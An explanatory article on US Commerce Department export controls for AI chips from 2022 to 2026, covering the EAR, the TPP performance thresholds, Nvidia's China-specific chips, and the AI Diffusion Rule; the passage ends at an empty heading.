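# US Commerce Department rules on AI chip exports, 2022 to 2026

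## How the Commerce Department controls AI chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which civilian goods with military uses may leave the United States, for whom and on what conditions. Since October 2022 those goods have included the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors designed by Nvidia, AMD and a few other companies. Data centers use thousands of these chips to train and run AI models. BIS publishes its controls in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and has rewritten the provisions on AI chips several times. The latest version, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply such chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

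### Why computing power

The United States controlled computer exports by speed well before anyone sold AI chips. After talks among the countries that coordinate their export lists, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit on Adjusted Peak Performance, a measure of how fast a whole computer does high-precision arithmetic. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 7, 2022 added a test for individual chips, along with controls on chipmaking equipment and supercomputers.

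BIS explained its concern in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule. Whoever has enough computing power can train and run models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or that support cyber-espionage and disinformation. (Under Executive Order 14434, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where nearly everyone else writes AI. The chips are the same.)

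The limits of the EAR help explain why BIS focuses on chips much more than on know-how. Published software and the results of fundamental research mostly fall outside the regulations, so a method for training a model can cross any border once someone has posted it online. Servers have to be physically delivered, which gives BIS a shipment to control. But hardware controls are hard to target because the same GPUs can train a model for a weapons laboratory or recommend videos. BIS acknowledged this in November 2026, when it exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products and posts for online shops and social networks, from the new license requirement.

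### BIS and the other departments

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the President signed on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense act. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), noted that ECRA gave the EAR a permanent statutory basis, wrote long-standing BIS policies into law and required no changes to the existing regulations. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. Lawyers still dispute whether ECRA covers computing sold as a service.

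The State Department licenses exports of weapons and defense services, the Energy Department controls exports of nuclear technology, and the Treasury administers sanctions. BIS controls AI chip exports, but other departments have a say in individual licenses. Under Executive Order 12981 of December 1995, State, Defense and Energy may review the applications that BIS receives. When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, where the chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the others. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the President. The U.S. Code allows the committee to decide cases on three subjects by majority vote: the hot sections of jet engines, commercial communication satellites, and emerging or foundational technology.

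### An imagined shipment to Malaysia

If a California company sells a hundred servers, each with eight high-end GPUs, to a data center operator in Johor, in southern Malaysia, the seller has to work out for itself whether it needs a license, and it is liable if it gets this wrong. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* has steps numbered up to 29, but they amount to a few questions about the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

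The seller first has to know whether the servers are "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over them. Items can be subject to the EAR without needing a license, as BIS explains in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, and so is every item of US origin, wherever it is. Servers on a loading dock in California are therefore subject to the EAR even if every component came from Asia.

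Shipping the servers from the United States to Johor is an export. If the Malaysian company later sells them to a buyer in Vietnam, that is a reexport, meaning a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If it sells them to another company in Malaysia, or keeps them but uses them for a different purpose, that is a transfer (in-country). BIS can require a license for any of the three, so its rules still apply to the servers after the sale. Goods that pass through Malaysia on their way to China count as an export to China. Renting out the servers' computing power is harder to classify because the servers don't move.

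Many AI servers never enter the United States. For example, a foundry in Taiwan might make the GPUs, a nearby factory might build them into servers, and the servers might ship straight to Johor. BIS has two ways to claim jurisdiction over such goods. One is based on their US content. Foreign-made goods become subject to the EAR when controlled US components exceed 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for the most heavily restricted destinations, and for some items BIS sets no minimum.

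The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how goods were made, not on what they contain. The version for advanced computing covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the US control list and the servers in entry 4A090. They meet its product test if they are the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if they are made in a plant that is itself the product of such technology or software or contains a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine is enough. Because advanced foundries outside China depend on American equipment, few of their AI chips fall outside this test. The rule also has a destination test. In the April 2026 text, it covered any location worldwide, and BIS amended this part of the regulations again in November.

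BIS enforces this kind of claim against foreign companies. In June 2026, it reported in *News and Updates* that Bosch, the German engineering group, had agreed to a penalty of about $36 million for sending some $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a license. The goods fell under a foreign direct product rule.

The California seller must classify its servers. The Commerce Control List is BIS's catalogue of controlled items, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components; in 4A090, the 4 stands for computers. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. The seller can classify the servers itself or ask BIS, which must answer. Whether the Johor servers belong in 4A090 depends on performance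 thresholds that BIS introduced in 2022 and rewrote in 2023. In this example, they do.

The exporter next checks the destination. Each entry on the list has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. For most entries, the exporter looks these up on the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and a column for each reason, where an X means that the shipment needs a license. For advanced chips, BIS gives the main list of destinations in the text of its regional-stability controls. BIS often refers to countries by group, each labeled with a letter and a number. Group A:5 contains close partners. The D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS can change many of a country's licensing terms at once by moving it to a different group. In July 2026, for example, it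 announced that the United Arab Emirates would move from D:3 and D:4 to A:5. Malaysia's treatment changed in November 2026, so the rules for the Johor order depend on the day it ships.

Even when the destination requires a license, the seller may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission to ship without one. Each exception has conditions on the item, the country, the end use and the end user. By claiming the exception in its export filing, the seller certifies that the export meets these conditions.

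The controls also depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. According to BIS (2025), a committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes Treasury adds names by majority vote. Exports to a listed party generally need a license, even if the goods could otherwise go to the same country without one. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million over machines that went to Korea for assembly and then to a listed company in China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the statute allows.

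A sale may need a license even if the buyer itself is not on the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the extension that November, and the suspension is due to end on November 9, 2026. For advanced chips, the license requirement also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the Johor company's parent is headquartered in Beijing, the servers need a license wherever they are going. The seller should keep checking after delivery. If the Johor company is added to the Entity List a year later, a software key that renews its right to use the servers will need the same license as the hardware.

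Last, the seller asks what the buyer will do with the servers. BIS's training slides, *Part 744 End-Use/End-User Controls*, use the term "catch-all" controls for rules that require a license for certain uses or users even when neither the item's classification nor the destination country would trigger one. Nuclear, missile and military-intelligence uses are long-standing examples. These controls can apply to EAR99 items as well as GPUs.

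### What the seller has to know

A rule about future use depends on what the seller knows, and the EAR does not require certainty. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer when a person deliberately avoids the facts. Under BIS's guidance, a seller may rely on what the customer says if there are no "red flags". If one appears, the seller has to investigate. If the seller cannot explain the red flag, it should either drop the deal or present the facts to BIS, for instance by applying for a license.

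For the Johor order, red flags might include a buyer with hardly any business history, an offer of cash where financing is normal, a freight forwarder as the final destination, or a refusal of routine installation. BIS added a red flag that fits AI servers closely, for orders whose ultimate owner or user is unclear when a seller of such equipment would normally know. Telling sales staff not to ask does not protect the seller. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. It can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company.

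Under this standard, an honest seller may lawfully ship to someone who plans to send the servers on to China, for example if the Johor company has a plausible website, a real building and a convincing story. The person who diverts the servers breaks the law. If the seller finds out, it can no longer service, finance or forward them, because the EAR forbids anyone to do so while knowing that a violation has occurred.

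### Needing a license and getting one

If a seller needs a license, BIS evaluates its application under a review policy, which is separate from the license requirement. The policy may set a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review with no stated presumption. The Entity List shows the license requirement and the review policy in separate columns.

The same license requirement can therefore amount to a ban or just add paperwork, depending on how BIS reviews applications. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, provided the applicants met certain security requirements. The chips still needed a license, so the list of items and countries that require one did not change.

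The phrase "case by case" also gives exporters limited information about their chances of getting a license. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, interprets the phrase to mean that BIS will be open to granting licenses, but lists the factors BIS will weigh as an open question. It also reports a presumption of approval for most shipments of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, so two data-center operators that both need a license can have quite different chances of getting one.

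### How BIS changes the rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue a final version that opponents can challenge in court. Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from most of the act, including the sections on rulemaking and judicial review. The U.S. Code instead requires the President to notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance of proposed amendments to the EAR and explain them.

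BIS usually regulates AI chips through interim final rules, which take effect at once and invite comments afterward. The October 2022 rule and the rule that revised it a year later were both interim final rules. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, with comments open for the following 60 days. Immediate effect stops buyers from stockpiling chips while officials deliberate, but companies submit their comments when the rule already binds them. BIS can also propose a rule before putting it into effect, as it did in July 2024 with *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), on support for foreign military and intelligence users.

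BIS can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter than by issuing a rule. Several sections of the EAR let BIS notify a company that a particular transaction needs a license, and the company then may not proceed without one. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS can first notify the company by phone if it sends written notice within two working days. The letter binds only its recipient, and a competitor with a similar product may not learn of it. Companies that receive no letter must still obey the rest of the regulations.

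BIS publishes non-binding guidance, including answers to common questions, advisory opinions and the red-flag procedure above, which by its own terms "does not change or interpret the EAR". Exporters follow it anyway, since BIS also investigates violations. BIS can announce that it will not enforce a rule. In May 2025 it said that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and it never enforced the scheme. In April 2026 the official regulations still contained the scheme's foreign direct product rule for AI model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. BIS did not remove the scheme's text until November 2026.

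## The October 2022 and October 2023 rules: setting a performance limit

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced entries 3A090, for the most powerful AI chips, and 4A090, for the computers that contain them. Exporters now needed a license to ship either to China, and BIS extended the requirement to Macau in January 2023. The October rule applied to every maker the same requirement that Commerce had imposed by letter in August on Nvidia and AMD for their top data-center chips, including Nvidia's A100 and its forthcoming successor, the H100.

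BIS also restricted the machines for manufacturing advanced chips, and it required a license for chips and computers that the seller knew would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room about 30 meters long, 13 wide and 3 high. Roughly 3,000 H100s have that much capacity, and a year later BIS asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly meet the definition.

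### Computing power and data rate

BIS wrote two tests into 3A090, and a chip needed a license only if it met both. The first set a limit of 4,800 on computing power, which the seller calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length of the operation. The second set a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the data rate, which the seller calculated by adding up the traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections to other chips, excluding memory.

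The data rate matters because developers split the training of a large model across hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results at every step. If the links are slow, even fast processors sit idle waiting for data.

Both limits were set at about the level of Nvidia's A100. That chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16, and its links to neighboring GPUs carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400. When the H100 came out, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, whose links carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. Adding the connection to the host computer brings the H800's total to about 528, still below 600, so it needed no license. It kept all of the H100's speed in the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers use for training,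 which was more than three times the limit on computing power.

BIS responded a year later with a rule, released on October 17, 2023, that dropped the data-rate test. It said it had learned that certain chips outside the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS told a commenter who wanted the transfer rate defined more clearly that the revised entry would keep it, but the published text of 3A090 has no such test. A data rate remains only in 3A991.p, an entry for less powerful chips that can normally be exported to commercial buyers in China without a license.

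### Counting operations

The test for computing power had problems of its own. Commenters complained that the word "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry, so two engineers could reach different TOPS figures for one chip. Others pointed out that a programmable chip has no fixed speed until someone programs it. BIS considered writing a practitioner's guide with its technical advisory committee and decided to simplify the formula instead. The result was total processing performance, or TPP:

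TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate step computes A × B + C, and neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. A seller can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations per second on the data sheet by the bit length. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 4,800 in both cases.

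For the H100, Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That number assumes "sparsity", a technique by which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and BIS counts only the speed without it, which is half as high:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figure gives the same result (1,979 × 8). At 32 bits the H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 2,144, but BIS uses the highest TPP at any bit length. If a package contains several processing units, the seller adds up their TPPs.

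BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area". That area includes only the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced factories. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4.

BIS added this second measure to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. For example, four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each would have slightly more computing power than an H100, but each would fall below the 2022 limit of 4,800 no matter how fast its links were. If each chip had 400 square millimeters of silicon, its performance density would be 10, which is high enough to require a license under the 2023 rule.

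### The new thresholds

BIS split the entry into two paragraphs. A chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of these conditions:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more; or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

A less powerful chip falls under 3A090.b if it meets either of these:

- its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its performance density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92; or
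- its TPP is 1,600 or more, and its performance density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Data-center chips in 3A090.a needed a license for China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. For 3A090.b, BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) license exception. An exporter with a written purchase order from a Chinese customer had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other departments then had 25 days to review the case, and the exporter could go ahead if they did not object. The exception did not cover military users. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year. In spring 2024, BIS confirmed in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access* that computers containing such chips needed the same notification.

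The rules treated gaming chips separately because fast graphics cards do much the same arithmetic as AI chips. 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. Such chips with a higher TPP could go to China under the NAC exception. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described this as a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was one of them.

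The table shows how both rules apply to Nvidia's data-center chips. It uses Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes, which are 826 square millimeters for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others. Link speeds are for connections between GPUs.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes (3A090.a) |
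| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes (3A090.a) |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes (3A090.a) |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes (3A090.a) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

### Why Nvidia could still sell the H20

Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by its die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of about 2.9. At that density, 3A090.b covered only chips with a TPP of at least 2,400. Chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 were covered only if their density was at least 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside both paragraphs of 3A090, and an ordinary commercial sale to China needed neither a license nor a notification.

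This result depends on the size of the die. On a die of 740 square millimeters or less, the same TPP of 2,368 would have meant a density of at least 3.2, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. To exceed 2,400 without entering 3A090.b, a chip would need a density below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, nearly twice what a standard chipmaking machine can print in one piece. The practical ceiling for a single large die was therefore just under 2,400, and the H20 reached almost 99 percent of that.

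The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100. The density test allowed this but made it expensive, because the buyer pays for nearly seven times as much advanced silicon, plus the additional servers and electricity. BIS still set no limit on how many chips below the thresholds a customer could buy.

With the data-rate test gone, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full data rate of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the H800. Neither rule limited memory, and the H20 came with 96 gigabytes running at 4 terabytes per second, against 80 gigabytes and about 3.35 terabytes per second on the standard H100. BIS had written the thresholds with training in mind. When a trained model is answering users, though, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was better at running models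 than its TPP would suggest.

BIS was aware that a limit on each chip is a crude way to control what people do with thousands of them, and in the 2023 rule it asked for designs that would limit how many chips could work together. One example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with one another but exchange data with anything outside the set at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. The chips would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, using keys stored in tamperproof hardware. A customer could then train small and medium-sized models but could not usefully link many sets together to train a very large one. BIS offered to exempt such products from 3A090 if someone could build them, and asked what they would cost and whether there was a market for them.

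### More countries, and a test for the buyer's headquarters

The 2022 license requirement covered only shipments to China and, from January 2023, Macau. BIS had since seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China, and worried about goods passing through third countries. From November 17, 2023, sellers needed a license to ship 3A090 chips and 4A090 servers to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, the groups of close partners. D:1 lists countries that raise national-security concerns, and D:4 lists those that raise missile-technology concerns. This extended the requirement to countries such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

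BIS would presume denial of license applications for exports to Macau and the D:5 countries, 22 of them by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's count. For the other countries on the list, it would presume approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A hospital in Riyadh and the Riyadh branch of a Beijing company therefore needed the same license, but BIS would presume approval for the hospital and denial for the branch. BIS also issued a temporary general license, valid through 2025, so that factories in the newly listed countries could keep assembling and testing these products for customers elsewhere.

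This still left most of the world, including Malaysia, where a Chinese company could take delivery of the chips without a license. BIS closed that route with an end-use control in section 744.23 of the EAR. The control required a license to send the chips and servers to any destination outside the listed countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The scope of that phrase was later disputed. BIS's example in the text was a cloud or data-server provider located abroad but headquartered in China.

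For the Johor data center in the earlier example, this meant a Malaysian-owned buyer could receive H100 servers without a license if nothing else about the sale required one, but a buyer with a parent company in Beijing could not. The requirement applied when the seller knew, in the EAR's broad sense of knowledge, who the goods were for. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to match, so chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to such a buyer would also be subject to the EAR.

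BIS left the meaning of "headquartered" open and invited comments on how to define it and whether sellers could get the information they needed to apply the definition. The term is hard to define for a company with a holding company in one country, managers in another and most of its engineers in a third. BIS also asked cloud companies what to do about customers who rent computing power, after a commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries.

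### BIS's reasons and the industry's objections

BIS justified the 2022 and 2023 rules on much the same military grounds as it would give in 2026, naming military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance among the uses it feared. It said it could not rely on separating civilian buyers from military ones, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it hard for an exporter to know that a sale will serve only civilian ends.

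The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and published its replies without naming the commenters. Some commenters supported the controls, including one who argued that they were necessary because pressure on China to stay at the frontier of AI would only grow. Another doubted that the controls would affect the Chinese military much, since its systems run mainly on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this was true of some weapons, but said it was not true of the most advanced ones or of the supercomputers that help to design them.

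BIS received several complaints about the rule's complexity. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate business to be safe. Another objected that a single controlled chip inside a general-purpose computer put the computer under 4A090. BIS kept that provision because buyers could otherwise get the chips by ordering them inside computers. It did change a clause that covered any product elsewhere on the control list that performed as well as a 3A090 chip. Exporters had found this clause nearly impossible to program into their compliance systems, so BIS named the nine entries it had in mind and gave each a separate paragraph for such products.

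Companies also wanted BIS to consult them before issuing rules and to give them more time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. In 2023 it allowed 30 days before most provisions took effect, but Nvidia disclosed on October 24 that the government had made the new requirements for its data-center chips effective immediately.

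The most serious objection for Nvidia and its competitors was commercial. Commenters argued that sales in China pay for research in the United States, that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts and technology, and that Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might try to do so, but argued that the controls covered "key gateway items" that China needed and could not make for itself. It promised to adjust the controls if that changed.

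### What the sales showed

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known evidence on whether the H800's slower links had mattered. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model, which was competitive with leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. The run took about 57 days and 2.8 million chip-hours, a figure that leaves out earlier experiments and so understates the total computing used to develop the model. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the reduced data rate, but the result still supports BIS's judgment in 2023 that the H800 was close enough to the H100 to need the same license. It also shows a drawback of taking a year to reach that judgment, because the H800s already delivered remained in use in China.

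Nvidia reported sales to China, including Hong Kong, of $5.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, the first full year under the 2023 rule. Sales to China almost tripled during the controls but fell from 21 to 13 percent of Nvidia's total, as demand elsewhere grew much faster. These figures are hard to interpret because they include gaming cards and other products, and nobody knows how much more Nvidia would have sold without the rules. The commenters who predicted lost business may well have been right about the share, but through January 2025 the controls had not eliminated the revenue that these commenters said paid for American research.

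The H20's success is also relevant to the claim that Chinese suppliers would take over. Throughout 2024 Chinese companies could buy AI chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, but they still bought the H20 in large numbers. This fits BIS's view that China could not yet replace the controlled chips, at least in the quantity and quality its AI companies wanted. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, since customers who can still get an H20 have little reason to take the trouble to switch to a domestic chip. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20 too.

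## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its withdrawal

Under the 2023 rule, a company in Malaysia or Portugal with no Chinese parent could buy any number of H100s from Nvidia without a license. BIS tried to end that on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, by issuing the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI technology around the world. The rule required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country and limited how many of them most countries could buy. It also placed export controls on AI models for the first time. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

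### Three groups of countries

The rule applied the worldwide license requirement to 3A090.a chips and the servers that contain them. For the weaker 3A090.b chips, BIS kept the 2023 list of countries. A buyer's chances of getting the powerful chips depended on its location and on where its ultimate parent was headquartered. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the rule's text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

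The first group consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries could receive chips within the group under a new license exception. They first had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission.

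The rule was strictest for Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS would presume denial of license applications for exports to them and to companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operated.

Nearly all other countries fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, and Poland, Portugal and several other members of the European Union. BIS would presume approval of license applications for these countries until each had received 790 million TPP of licensed chips between 2025 and 2027, and would then refuse further applications. That is about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A country's allocation could be as much as doubled if its government gave the United States security assurances.

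BIS set these limits in TPP, so buyers of newer chips would have reached them with fewer chips. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a limit of 790 million TPP would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

### What a Malaysian company could have bought

If the company in Johor, Malaysian-owned and without Chinese ties, had wanted its hundred servers with eight H100s each while the rule was in operation, the order would have come to 800 × 15,832, or about 12.7 million TPP. Malaysia was in the middle group, and the company would have had four ways to get computing power.

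| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | About 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary license | Malaysia's allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | About 50,000 for the whole country |
| Approval as a national operator | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Renting from an approved foreign cloud company | 7 percent of that company's AI computing power in any one middle-group country | Depends on the cloud company |

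The low-volume exception would have covered this order. The company would have certified that it had not used up its yearly allowance, and the seller would have notified BIS before shipping, as the rule required for any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). The company could have placed a second order of the same size that year, but not a third. The allowance belonged to the ultimate parent, so a group could not get more by ordering through several subsidiaries. The order would not have reduced Malaysia's allocation, because BIS counted only the chips it licensed.

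The company would have needed a license for 10,000 H100s, which total 158 million TPP, a fifth of Malaysia's allocation. BIS did not divide a country's allocation among companies, so a few large early orders could have left nothing for later applicants. The seller had to submit a purchase order with the application, which made it harder to reserve chips without a real sale.

A company with bigger plans could have applied to become a National Validated End User, an operator that BIS had checked in advance. Each approved operator would have had its own limit in each country, separate from the country's allocation. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the maximum at 320,000 advanced GPUs. The operator had to meet security standards based on those the US government sets for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited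 assessor had to attest to its compliance every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain, give BIS a list of its customers and show that it could verify the chips were still in Malaysia, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Approval also depended on an arrangement between the Malaysian and US governments.

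Finally, the Johor company could have rented computing power from a foreign cloud company with "universal" approval, which was open only to companies from the first group. A cloud company with this approval could put up to 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first group, and up to 7 percent in any single country there. If it was American, it also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the country's whole allocation for ordinary licenses. The Johor company could have used them to run AI models, or to train models not powerful enough to fall under the rule's other main control.

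### The control on model weights

BIS added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers do not publish the weights. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed would need about 58 days to perform that many operations, and longer in practice. With the 1,700 H100s allowed under the low-volume exception, the same run would take almost two years, which helps explain why BIS was willing to let smaller orders through without a license.

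The threshold would also have risen as developers published stronger models, because BIS would not control a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published one. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* noted that the control did not cover models with freely available weights. A company could still sell access to a closed model over the internet, since its customers never receive the weights.

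Anyone sending controlled weights abroad needed a license, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the first group. A company from the first group could keep its weights in its own data center in Malaysia if the site met certain security requirements, but could not give a Malaysian company a copy. BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models trained abroad, making weights subject to the EAR if the chips used to train them were.

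BIS also added a red flag for cloud companies that trained such a model for a customer from outside the first group. The customer might later move the weights to a country for which a license was required, and BIS warned that the cloud company could then be liable for aiding the violation.

### The arguments over the caps

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes two aims of the rule: to keep adversaries from getting what they need to build advanced AI, and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The caps served both aims by limiting how many chips could be smuggled out of a country and by preventing a country that could import only 50,000 chips from becoming the place where most of the world's large models are trained. Reports from approved operators would also have shown BIS where chips were, whereas under the 2023 rule BIS depended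 mostly on sellers' judgment at the time of sale. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* described the rule as trying to balance denying advanced AI to competitors against spreading its benefits within a system led by the United States.

Several prominent AI companies criticized the rule and others supported it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported it and asked for a lower limit on orders that needed no license, because smugglers could exploit this exception. A smuggler with ten unrelated front companies could have claimed 17,000 H100s a year through the exception.

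ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD argued the limits would push countries toward Chinese suppliers. Few countries could have switched quickly, since Chinese chipmakers were not meeting domestic demand in 2024, and the country cap would have affected only those that planned to buy tens of thousands of chips. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because a government planning data centers for the 2030s might well hesitate to depend on a supplier that had just put a quota on it, even one it was unlikely to reach.

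Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar complaint for the cloud companies at a Senate hearing in May 2025. He said the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The rule's defenders could answer that it favored companies like Microsoft over their foreign competitors. An American cloud company with universal approval could have served those nations from its own data centers, and BIS would have let it rent them capacity for running models. But the company would still have had to plan its foreign data centers around the rule's percentage limits, and to build more in the United States or allied countries before expanding elsewhere.

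The European Commission objected that the rule reduced partners to "second-tier status." It wanted all EU members to be able to buy advanced chips without limits and said that selling to them was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had offered countries in the middle group larger allocations in exchange for security assurances, but even a doubled allocation would still limit their purchases, and the rule gave no procedure for joining the first group. BIS's concern about smuggling also explains a cap on a Southeast Asian trading hub much better than a cap on Portugal.

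Under the new administration, Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The rule was long, with three country groups, three new license exceptions and two kinds of approved operator. Much of that complexity came from BIS's attempts to spare buyers from needing individual licenses. A worldwide license requirement with no exceptions would have been shorter but far harsher.

### The decision not to enforce it

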